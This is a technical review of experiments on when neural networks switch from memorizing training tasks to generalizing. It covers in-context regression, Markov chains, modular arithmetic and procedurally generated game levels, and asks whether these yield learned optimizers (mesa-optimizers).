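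A heuristic can encode the same information. In the example of the stiff door, the rule "step right if k is below 3, otherwise left" passes all ten bets, and an observer can read the probability of 0.3 from it. The rest of the goal doesn't require planning either. Cifuentes points out that after the first step an agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually come back to the door. He adds that the result might not hold if the goals penalized slow agents. As they stand, the goals don't reward finding short routes, which is one of the main uses of planning.

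Learned optimization also requires an internal objective, whereas in the 2025 theorem the agent is given its goal from outside. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* places the 2024 result within a wider effort to prove which properties selection produces in agents, and lists general-purpose search separately from world models. Evidence of planning has to come from elsewhere, such as the experiments that overwrite internal plans in Sokoban agents.

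The theorem makes it harder to argue that a broadly competent network would have nothing to search with. The table of answers is also unrealistic for deep goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially), so a network of limited size can't store a separate answer for each one. It has to work out most of its answers, which it could do by predicting and comparing outcomes or by applying rules shared across goals that already have the right probabilities built in.

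## How many tasks it takes

Several groups have trained small transformers on a known number of tasks and tested them on new ones to find how many tasks it takes before a network switches from storing answers to working them out. They chose very simple tasks, partly so that they could calculate a perfect memorizer's output and compare it with the network's.

### Linear regression with a fixed stock of tasks

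*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed of these experiments. It uses linear regression, which means predicting a number y from a list of numbers x. Each y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, plus random noise. The list of weights, w, is the task. In the main experiments, x and w had eight entries each and the noise had a variance of 0.25. The network received a sequence of 16 pairs of x and y, all generated with the same w, and had to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it, without being given w.

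Before training, the experimenters drew M weight vectors at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Each vector defined a task, and every training sequence used one of these M tasks. The x values and the noise were new each time, so only the M vectors were worth memorizing. To test the network on new tasks, they drew new vectors from the same distribution.

Two known solutions serve as references. The memorizing solution assumes that the current task is one of the M stored vectors, and it estimates w by a weighted average of them:

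ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Here σ² is the noise variance, and the inner sum runs over the pairs seen so far. Stored vectors that fit those pairs better get more weight. No method does better on the training tasks.

The generalizing solution is ridge regression, which ignores the stored vectors:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y holds the matching outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a weight vector directly to these input-output pairs and pulls it slightly toward zero, because weights near zero are the most common in the Gaussian distribution. No method does better on new tasks drawn from that distribution.

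A one-dimensional example shows how much the two solutions can differ. Suppose the stored tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the network is given four points, each with x = 1 and y = 0.3. The squared errors add up to 1.96 for w = 1 and 6.76 for w = −1. With a noise variance of 0.25, w = 1 gets about 15,000 times as much weight as w = −1, so the memorizing solution gives 0.9999. Ridge regression gives 4 × 0.3 / (4 + 0.25), or about 0.28.

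More data makes the memorizing solution worse in this example. It gives 0.83 after one point, and each further point raises the probability it assigns to the wrong task. Ridge regression starts at 0.24 and approaches 0.3. But if the true task is w = 1 and the four outputs are all close to 1, the memorizing solution is almost exactly right, while ridge regression gives 0.94. Memorizing is the better strategy as long as the tasks come from the stored set.

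### Where the switch happens

The base network had eight layers. With up to about 64 training tasks, it performed almost exactly like the memorizing solution, doing well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved gradually toward those of ridge regression. This gradual change had no obvious cut-off, so Raventós and colleagues examined how more training on the same tasks affected the network.

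With up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, extra practice on a fixed set of tasks made the network better at memorizing them, as one would expect. With 2¹⁵ = 32,768 or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression instead. The task-diversity threshold therefore lies between these two numbers, whether the extra practice comes from larger batches or longer training. Because extra practice has opposite effects on either side of the threshold, Raventós and colleagues infer that the change would be sudden if each task had unlimited data.

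This is odd because, above the threshold, the memorizing solution still has the lower training loss. In the standard run, the network trained on 128 million sequences, or about 7,800 for each of 16,384 tasks. The loss measured only its predictions on those tasks, yet with enough tasks, training produced a solution that was slightly worse on them and much better on tasks outside the training set.

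A possible explanation is that the network still memorizes, but imprecisely. If it stored each vector as a blurred cloud, the clouds would cover some of the space between the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues calculated how well such a memorizer would do with the best possible amount of blur. From 2¹³ tasks upward, the network outperformed this memorizer on new tasks.

Too little training doesn't seem to explain the result either. A smaller network with four layers had a threshold near 2^11.5, or about 2,900 tasks, and training four times as long did not change it. With fewer tasks, networks of this size first moved toward ridge regression and then drifted back to memorizing, so the result also depends on when training stops.

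Several other choices moved the threshold:

- Weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, lowered it. But the networks with more weight decay also matched ridge regression less closely.
- Extra depth or width raised it in the small network. In the base network, extra width made no difference.
- More dimensions raised it, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32.

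The last result is strong evidence against memorization. The threshold only doubled when the dimension doubled, whereas the number of stored vectors needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the dimension.

These results support the 2019 argument's claim that variety pushes networks away from stored answers, but they give much less support to its claim about search. The memorizing solution scores every stored vector against the data, which looks more like a search than the ridge formula does. Ridge regression does give the weights that minimize an objective (the squared error plus a penalty on large weights), and a network could find them by improving a first guess step by step or calculate them more directly. Matching predictions can't show which method a network uses, and Raventós and colleagues say that testing whether trained transformers perform gradient descent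 internally would take more experiments.

### Other tasks, other counts

Regression tasks all have the same simple form. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues instead made tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. For each task, they applied a random linear transformation to the pixels and shuffled the labels, so that a 3 might be labeled as a 7. The transformer saw a series of these transformed images with their labels and had to label the next one.

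The networks went through three stages as the number of tasks grew. With few tasks, they labelled even the first image well and did not improve over the sequence, presumably because they could identify the task from one scrambled image. With more tasks, they improved over the sequence, but only on tasks they had trained on, which suggests that they used the examples to recognize the task. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks, they also improved on new tasks. Many experiments that look for a threshold would miss the middle stage, since a network that recognizes tasks from examples is already doing a kind of in-context learning.

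A control experiment shows that the examples in the input matter. Larger versions of a simpler network that received only one image at a time could fit more tasks, roughly in proportion to their size, but they never generalized to new tasks because they had no examples to infer them from.

The skill also partly carried over to other image collections. After 99 labelled examples, a transformer trained only on tasks made from digits labelled 62% of clothing images correctly, compared with 51% for ordinary gradient descent given the same examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its accuracy was 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. Kirsch and colleagues call the learned procedure general-purpose, which fairly describes what it can be applied to but not how well it works.

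*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks in which z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. Each pair (a, b) defines one task, and since a and b can each take 29 values, there are 841 tasks. The network sees up to 32 examples of x, y and z and has to work out the rule. A six-layer transformer began to solve unseen tasks when training included about 256 tasks, or 30% of the total.

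That figure depends heavily on the set-up. With 256 tasks, the six-layer network learned to solve new tasks but lost the ability as training continued, while a four-layer network kept it and a two-layer network never gained it. He et al. picked the training tasks in sets of four that form rectangles in the grid of possible pairs, and gave every task an equal share of each batch. When they filled the batches at random, the networks could not learn any of the tasks. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of arithmetic and also varies one coefficient at a time, so that the network can build on what it has already learned.

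He and colleagues also studied how the networks reach their answers. With very few examples, the networks look for an example that is a multiple of the new question. If x = 2 and y = 3 give z = 1, then x = 4 and y = 6 must give 2. With about ten examples, the four-layer network combines several. If a second example shows that x = 1 and y = 0 give 6, adding the two shows that x = 3 and y = 3 give 7. The two-layer network never learned to combine examples well. Both methods work for any a and b, but they consist of matching, multiplying and adding. Nothing in this account requires the network to generate possible answers and pick the one that scores best. But He and colleagues admit that they don't understand what every part of the deeper networks does.

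### A case with an exact answer

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the threshold for a simplified system. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input, and linear attention is a stripped-down version that mathematicians can analyse. The task is again linear regression, with k training tasks in d dimensions. Lu and colleagues measure memorizing by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. With very long inputs and a very large amount of training data, the gap is proportional to

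1 − k/d when k is less than d, and 0 when k is greater than d.

The transition therefore occurs exactly where the number of tasks equals their dimension. This is geometrically plausible because 60 tasks in 100 dimensions leave 40 independent directions in which no training task has any component, so training provides no information about them. A hundred random tasks leave no such direction. When inputs are shorter, the gap shrinks smoothly as tasks are added and does not vanish at k = d. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, and Lu and colleagues support them with simulations.

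For eight dimensions, this theory predicts the transition at eight tasks, while the base network of Raventós and colleagues needed more than 16,000. Part of the difference arises because a single linear attention layer can't compute the memorizing solution's weighted average, so it has no good way to look up stored tasks. But when Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with two blocks of layers, the gap closed at slightly fewer tasks than dimensions.

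The amount of training may explain some of the remaining difference. Those transformers trained on 4,000 to 64,000 distinct sequences, compared with 128 million in the regression experiments. Below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, more data per task pushed networks toward memorizing, so a lightly trained network may appear to generalize when a heavily trained one with the same number of tasks would not. The two groups also define the threshold differently. Lu and colleagues look for the number of tasks at which new tasks stop being harder than old ones, while Raventós and colleagues look for the number at which more data per task stops encouraging memorizing.

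| Experiment | What counts as one task | Tasks at the transition | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, base network | A vector of 8 weights | 16,384 to 32,768 | Lower with weight decay, higher with more dimensions |
| Raventós and colleagues, small network | A vector of 8 weights | About 2,900 | Higher with more depth or width |
| Kirsch and colleagues | One scrambling of the pixels and labels of digit images | At least 8,192 | Needs a large enough network |
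| He and colleagues | A pair of coefficients | About 256 of 841 | Depends on depth, length of training and choice of tasks |
| Lu and colleagues, linear attention | A vector of d weights | d | Exact only with very long inputs and ample data |

### Many tasks from a narrow region

In the regression experiments described so far, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* varies the breadth of the training tasks separately from their number. Each task is a vector of length one in ten dimensions, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere. Training uses only tasks within a certain angle of a fixed pole. An angle of 15° gives a small cap around the pole, 90° half the sphere, and 180° all of it.

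In the main experiment, every training sequence used a newly drawn task, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited. With caps of less than about 120°, the networks still did well only inside the region they had trained on, so having more tasks didn't make up for drawing them from too narrow a region. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had never trained. When the outputs contained noise, the transition moved to about 135°.

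The transition stayed near 120° when the number of dimensions changed, and it came at the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers. The threshold number of tasks, by contrast, depends on dimension and, in small networks, on depth. But in one nonlinear problem, the transition came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the experimenters sampled the tasks.

A cap with an angle of 120° also covers most of the sphere's surface, 75% in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. Every task outside the cap is the opposite of one inside it, with the sign of each weight reversed. A network that handles a task can therefore handle its opposite too, if it has learned that reversing the outputs reverses the weights. The result shows generalization beyond the training region, but to tasks that are very simply related to familiar ones.

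Other shifts are harder. The same paper cites experiments by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. The paper suggests they failed because such tasks have zero similarity, by the usual measure, to any training task.

To see how the number of tasks and their breadth interact, the experimenters trained 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of 15° to 180°. Some networks failed on all new tasks, and others handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. Only networks trained on enough tasks from a wide enough cap handled the whole sphere. Anyone who tested only tasks from inside the cap would count the last two groups as generalizing.

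Narrow training also has an advantage. When only a few examples were available, networks trained on small caps predicted better within their region than ordinary least squares, the standard method that assumes nothing about where the task lies. Their training had already narrowed down the likely tasks, while a general procedure has to get that information from the examples. The comparison between one maze and a million mazes doesn't show this disadvantage of general procedures.

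### When more tasks make things worse

Training tasks may vary in every direction but only slightly in some of them. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) extended the linear-attention theory to this case in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. They found that the error on test tasks includes a misalignment term, which is large when the test tasks vary most in directions where the training tasks vary little.

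The simplest measure of this kind divides the test variance in each direction by the training variance and averages the results. Suppose training tasks have a variance of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another. The measure is about 0.56 if all the test variance, say 2, lies in the first direction, and 5 if it all lies in the second, even though the variety in training is the same. The measure that Letey and colleagues derive also accounts for the limited number of tasks and examples. In a two-layer transformer, its rank correlation with the difficulty of different test distributions was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple version and 0.39 for a widely used measure of similarity.

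In the theory, adding tasks from the training distribution lowers the error when training and test are well aligned, but can raise it when they are badly aligned. With more tasks, the system learns more precisely which directions matter in training, and this can hurt if the test depends on other directions.

Training on the test distribution isn't always best either. When there are few training tasks, the theory gives a lower error if they concentrate on fewer directions than the test tasks do, because the system then learns a few important directions well instead of many badly. The benefit shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration raises the error. A developer who wants good performance on a known range of tasks may therefore do better with less varied training tasks when few are available.

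### Why the numbers don't carry over to large models

These thresholds are hard to apply to large language models because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text. Translating from French, translating a French poem and translating one line of that poem could be three tasks or one. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to sort text into tasks and measure its diversity. Their threshold also depends on the dimension of the task, and a task such as summarizing a letter has no known dimension.

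The numbers can't be scaled up with network size either, because the direction of the effect differs between experiments. In the small regression networks, more capacity raised the threshold. In the image experiments, generalization appeared only when the network was large enough. In the arithmetic experiments, two-layer networks were too shallow at 256 tasks, and six-layer networks eventually went back to memorizing.

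Each experiment also used one family of tasks for which a single short procedure works. Text contains many families of tasks, some with far more examples than others. A language model could be far above the threshold for simple arithmetic, which appears in many variants, and far below it for a rare kind of puzzle, so there might be no single threshold for the whole model. The regression networks also trained on each task thousands of times, while Lu and colleagues point out that large language models usually train on almost entirely fresh examples.

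The method of Raventós and colleagues may apply more widely than the numbers they report. It requires only a family of tasks that experimenters can define and hold fixed while they add data, and they don't need to know the threshold in advance. A model is probably below the threshold if extra training on the same tasks makes it worse at new tasks from that family, and probably above it if the extra training makes it better.

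## Why the change from memorizing to generalizing happens where it does

Training often produces the generalizing solution even where memorizing would give a lower loss, and researchers have proposed three explanations. The capacity account is that the network runs out of room to store tasks. The speed account is that the network has enough room but learns the general method before it finishes memorizing. The loss-complexity account is that training favours the simpler solution until there is enough data for its worse fit to outweigh its simplicity.

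### A race between two circuits

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) compared the capacity and speed accounts in a small transformer. Before training, they made K pairs, each with an item (a random list of 63 numbers) and a random label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence showed 100 of these pairs and then repeated one of the items without its label, which the network had to supply. The network could store every item's label in its parameters, or it could find the item earlier in the sequence and copy its label, which is the only one of the two methods that works for new items.

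The transformer had one attention layer followed by a perceptron, a plain stack of layers. It memorized when K was far below about 10,000 and copied when K was far above that. Near 10,000, some networks memorized and others copied, with few in between, although they differed only in their random starting values.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a minimal model in which the two methods have separate parts. The perceptron sees only the final item x and produces a score z_mem. The attention part produces

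z_copy = w Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ, where aⱼ is proportional to exp(β xⱼ·x).

Here xⱼ and ℓⱼ are the earlier items and their labels. The number β sets how strongly attention concentrates on items that match x, and w sets how much the copied label counts. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability. Early in training, gradient descent changes w and β at the rates

dw/dt = (c/n)(e^β − c′w) and dβ/dt = (c/n)we^β,

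where n is the number of pairs in a sequence and c′ lies between 0 and 1. The important quantity is c, the average probability that the perceptron alone gives to the wrong label. It starts at one half, when the perceptron is guessing, and falls toward zero as the perceptron memorizes. Both rates are proportional to c, so copying develops more and more slowly as memorizing progresses. The perceptron learns at its normal rate in the meantime, because the copying part has almost no effect on the output until it suddenly starts to work.

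Copying therefore appears only if it develops before memorizing is complete. In the model, copying takes time proportional to the sequence length n, while memorizing takes time that grows roughly as K^0.7. The two times are equal at a threshold value of K proportional to n^1.43. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 when they varied the sequence length in the original transformer, so doubling the length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

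The capacity account doesn't predict this, because longer sequences don't increase the perceptron's capacity. Separate tests indicated that the perceptron could memorize 50,000 pairs, five times the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out capacity limits in other networks. In their equations, if a perceptron is too small to memorize everything, c stays above zero and copying always develops eventually.

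The race between memorizing and copying also depends on chance imbalances in the labels. In most random sequences, one label is slightly more common than the other, and the missing label is slightly more likely to be the common one. This regularity pushes w above zero, which gets copying started. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind, the threshold rose greatly, and in many runs gradient descent never reached the copying solution, even though it would have solved the task just as well as before. Hubinger and colleagues had this kind of obstacle in mind when they treated reachability as a separate question.

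### Fit against simplicity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes the same change without referring to circuits. It treats a network's output as a weighted average of what the memorizing and generalizing solutions would predict. After T training steps on D tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

γT^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC.

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalizing solution's, and ΔC is how much more complex the memorizing solution is. A solution's complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data it requires and raising the compressed size to a fitted power. The memorizing solution's data include every stored task, so ΔC grows with D. The numbers γ and α are also fitted.

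Early in training, T is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours generalizing. As T grows, the better fit of memorizing gets more weight and eventually outweighs its greater complexity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔC = 10. The odds are then even after 10,000 steps. If adding tasks doubles ΔC to 20 without changing ΔL, the odds are not even until 40,000 steps.

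The paper tests the formula in three settings: estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws, linear regression, and a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task. With only three fitted numbers, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs throughout training. Averaged over many combinations of network width, sequence length and task dimension, it explained 97% of the variance in the regression outputs and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn outputs. In the labelling task, the mean agreement was 0.92.

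The formula also predicts that the time until memorizing takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The urn experiments matched this prediction except in the last two measurements. Wider networks memorized more, and the formula reproduced this with a smaller complexity penalty. Even with many tasks, the urn networks slowly drifted toward memorizing. This conflicts with the conclusion of Raventós and colleagues that more training above their threshold only brings a network closer to the general solution.

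A good fit doesn't establish that simplicity causes the change. The size of a compressed file is a rough guide to how hard a solution is for a transformer to implement, which the paper calls a crucial limitation. The speed account explains why nearly identical networks end up at opposite extremes near the threshold, but the formula doesn't, because it gives a single blend of the two solutions for each D and T. The two accounts are compatible if simpler solutions are usually quicker to learn. Reddy is an author of both papers.

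### Two boundaries in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a place for both speed and capacity. Their tasks were Markov chains, random processes in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of 100 probabilities. A two-layer transformer trained on sequences from K such chains and had to predict the next state. Depending on K and on how long it had trained, the network was in one of four phases:

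- Frequency counting: the network predicts each state in proportion to how often it has appeared in the sequence.
- Pair counting: it predicts from how often each state has followed the current one.
- Recognition by frequencies: it uses the frequencies to identify which of the K chains it is seeing and applies that chain's stored probabilities.
- Recognition by pairs: it does the same using pairs of neighbouring states, which identify the chain more reliably.

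Both kinds of counting work on new chains, and both kinds of recognition are forms of memorizing. Every network began with frequency counting. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then moved to recognition, while those trained on more switched abruptly to pair counting, the best general method. The time of this switch didn't depend on the number of chains, but memorizing took longer when there were more of them.

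Two interventions support the explanation that learning speed sets the boundary at 94. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of pair counting, the boundary roughly doubled. The architecture stayed the same, so limited capacity can't explain that shift. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network each chain's identity, the boundary rose about tenfold.

With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network learned pair counting first, then switched to recognition by pairs after enough training. Recognition needs a shorter sequence to predict well, so it has the lower training loss if the network can store the chains. Above about 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues expect pair counting to last.

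| Number of chains | What the network learns first after frequency counting | After very long training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognition | Recognition |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Pair counting | Recognition |
| Above about 7,000 | Pair counting | Pair counting (expected) |

The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no finite run can show that pair counting lasts forever. The time from the start of pair counting to its replacement grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 144 times as long with 6,500. A second estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorized, gave about 5,000.

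Gibson and colleagues attribute this upper boundary to limited capacity. In the recognition circuit, the network summarizes the sequence in a task vector, which later layers turn into probabilities. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one layer from the part that reads the task vector lowered the limit tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that builds it made little difference. Telling the chains apart was apparently easier than retrieving the right probabilities for each. Whether generalization appears in this setting therefore depends on speed, and whether it lasts probably depends on capacity.

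### How generalization can disappear

Singh, Chan and colleagues gave the first full report of such a loss in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). They trained a 12-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each sequence contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. Some of the labelled images always belonged to the same class as the last image, so the network could find the correct label in the sequence. The network could also memorize the label, because each class kept the same one throughout training. To test for in-context learning, they relabelled the classes at random as 0 or 1.

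Performance on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same settings missed the fall because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million.

Training on more classes delayed the loss of in-context learning. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 images preserved it better than 1,600 classes of 160. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they suggest that the many classes and uneven frequencies found in language may have delayed a similar loss in those models.

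Both methods can solve the task perfectly, so it is less obvious why the network should end up memorizing here. Singh and colleagues suspected that attention never matches images quite exactly, which leaves a small error that memorized labels can remove. Later experiments in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation, since in-context learning persisted when the image to be labelled was identical to one of the labelled images.

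In the same experiments, a mixed method took over rather than pure memorizing. The network used its stored knowledge of which label belonged to an image, but only to choose between the labels present in the sequence. It reused the second layer of the old circuit almost unchanged, and only the first layer took on a new role. The slow development of this mixed method also helped in-context learning to appear. The assumption in Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model that the two circuits are separate therefore doesn't hold everywhere.

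Regularization, which penalizes large parameters, has seemingly contradictory effects. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a moderate penalty on the whole network appeared to prevent the loss of in-context learning, but in Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, a penalty causes that loss. In their model, memorizing continues very slowly after copying appears. As memorizing makes copying less necessary, the penalty on w shrinks w back toward zero. The results are consistent if the effect depends on which part of the network is penalized. Nguyen and Reddy penalized the copying part more heavily. When Singh and colleagues penalized only the attention layers, in-context learning still faded, and when they penalized the layers that probably store labels, it lasted better.

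These results qualify the 2019 argument. If the set of training tasks is finite and training is long, the pressure toward a general method can reverse. The model of optimization power doesn't include this possibility, because it treats every extra bit as useful. Suppose instead that a maze needs only ten bits and further bits bring no benefit. Storing routes for 1,000 mazes then takes 10,000 bits. A training budget of 2,000 bits would leave two per maze and make a general method worthwhile, but a budget of 20,000 could cover every maze by tuning alone. The pressure therefore depends on how diverse the tasks are relative to the amount of training. Generating new mazes throughout training avoids the problem, because the network never trains repeatedly on a fixed set.

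### What the generalizing circuit computes

The circuit behind pair counting is a version of the induction head, which researchers first identified in transformers with few layers. It requires two attention layers. The first copies information about each state into the next position, so each position also records the state before it. The second attends to positions whose recorded predecessor matches the current state and reads the states there. If state 7 followed four of the five earlier occurrences of state 3, the circuit predicts state 7 with a probability of about 80% when state 3 occurs again.

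This circuit matches and copies. It scores earlier positions by their similarity to the current state and uses the scores to look up evidence. It doesn't generate possible answers and compare how well they meet an objective, so it isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition. The recognition circuit isn't an optimizer either. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network used the second chain's probabilities, as expected of a lookup.

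A stronger candidate comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They showed that one layer of linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on a regression problem. Suppose the layer has to predict y as w·x from n examples. Starting from w = 0, one step that reduces the average squared error gives

w = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

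Here η is the step size. Linear attention can compute this sum by multiplying x by each xᵢ, weighting each result by yᵢ and adding them up. For the examples (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.2, the first step gives w = 1 and the second gives w = 1.5, which is closer to the true value of 2.

Trained networks matched this construction closely. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best step size, and it failed in the same way on inputs outside the training range. After a simple rescaling, its parameters also matched the constructed ones. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was weaker with standard attention.

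These experiments trained networks explicitly on regression problems. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained networks to predict the next observation in a sequence. Each observation depended on earlier ones through a rule that changed from sequence to sequence. The early layers joined neighbouring observations into pairs, as the first layer of an induction head does. The later layers appeared to fit a linear model to these pairs, improving it from layer to layer. The prediction error of a seven-layer transformer fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The experimenters had tuned the algorithm's settings for best performance, not to imitate the network.

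Other researchers dispute which algorithm the networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error and so needs fewer steps. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proposes gradient descent with rescaled steps. Both are still optimization methods. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) is a more serious problem for the general claim. It proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but generally doesn't learn plain gradient descent otherwise.

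Von Oswald and colleagues call the mechanism a mesa-optimizer to emphasize that training produced it, but the 2019 definition also requires a search guided by an explicit objective. The one-layer network hardly qualifies, because its single step from zero is just a weighted sum of labels. Networks with several layers come closer. If the proposed account is right, each layer improves a candidate model using the remaining errors, although the network never has to compute the total error it is reducing. On a lenient reading, this is a narrow kind of learned optimization, in which the network searches for prediction-rule weights that fit the sequence so far, an objective close to the training objective. The process doesn't compare actions or their consequences.

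The evidence also does little to show whether diversity produced this mechanism. In the main regression experiments, every training step used newly drawn tasks, so the network never had a fixed set to memorize. To test the 2019 claim, experimenters would have to vary the number of training tasks and check each time whether the network improves a candidate model from layer to layer.

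## Reinforcement learning on generated levels and randomized physics

The 2019 argument concerns networks that act, such as one that walks through mazes. Reinforcement learning on generated levels is much closer to this than regression is. Here too, researchers have measured how many training levels a network needs before it can handle new ones.

### From 100 levels to an unlimited supply

In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents on a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. Touching any obstacle is fatal. Eight agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level each time it played, about 2 million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so those with fewer levels practised each one more often.

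The same researchers also built a maze game, with mazes ranging from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch around it, so they gave its network a memory. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents solved in each game.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
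| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The performance gap between training levels and new levels almost disappears by 16,000 training levels in CoinRun, but only at around 100,000 in the mazes. The CoinRun figures depend heavily on the network. An older, smaller network solved 90% of new levels after training on an unlimited supply of levels, while the network in the table solved 91% after training on only 2,000.

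Kruskal's algorithm generated the mazes without loops, so following a wall would lead to the goal in every maze, though perhaps not always within the limit of 500 steps. Given such a short general rule, it is surprising that the agents needed to train on tens of thousands of mazes before they did equally well on new ones. The number of levels needed to close the gap evidently depends on how easily a network finds a general solution. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the agents' type of memory may have been poorly suited to the task.

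In a third game, with several coins per level, the average training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the number of levels rose from 100 to 1,600, then climbed to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The 2019 model of optimization power can't produce this rise, because adding instances in that model only spreads the same training more thinly. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the varied difficulty of the levels acts as a curriculum, and that agents trained on more levels are more likely to learn skills that help across all of them. If so, the levels must share much of their structure, which favours heuristics in the extended version of the model.

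### Sixteen games

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the comparison to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes a new version of CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In some games the gap was small because the agents did badly on both.

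In another experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order and had to complete each one before they saw the next. Their scores improved steadily, and in most games they became competent at the first several levels. But when the same agents were tested on levels in random order, they proved to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Training on a single level can also fail. The experimenters picked one especially hard level in each of eight games, and their standard agent had earned no reward on any of them after 200 million steps. Random moves almost never reached the goal, so training had nothing to reinforce. More levels can make learning easier for an agent that has to discover solutions by trial and error, because some levels will be simple enough to solve by luck. In the original contrast between one maze and a million, one maze was the easy case because the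 network only had to store its turns.

These curves are now several years old, and much of the later work fixed the number of levels to compare training methods. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used 500 CoinRun levels and treated an agent trained on unlimited levels as the gold standard. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training on the first 200 levels of each Procgen game as common practice. Such studies can show that one method generalizes better than another from a small set of levels, but not how adding more varied levels would affect generalization.

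### What a closed gap shows

As with held-out mazes, scoring as well on new levels as on training levels rules out only memorization. Cobbe and colleagues designed the Procgen games so that success depends mainly on recognizing important objects and making the right quick movements. An agent that has learned to recognize saws and jump when one comes near can survive in levels it has never seen. This is a shared heuristic, and how well it works depends on how reliably the network recognizes saws against unfamiliar backgrounds.

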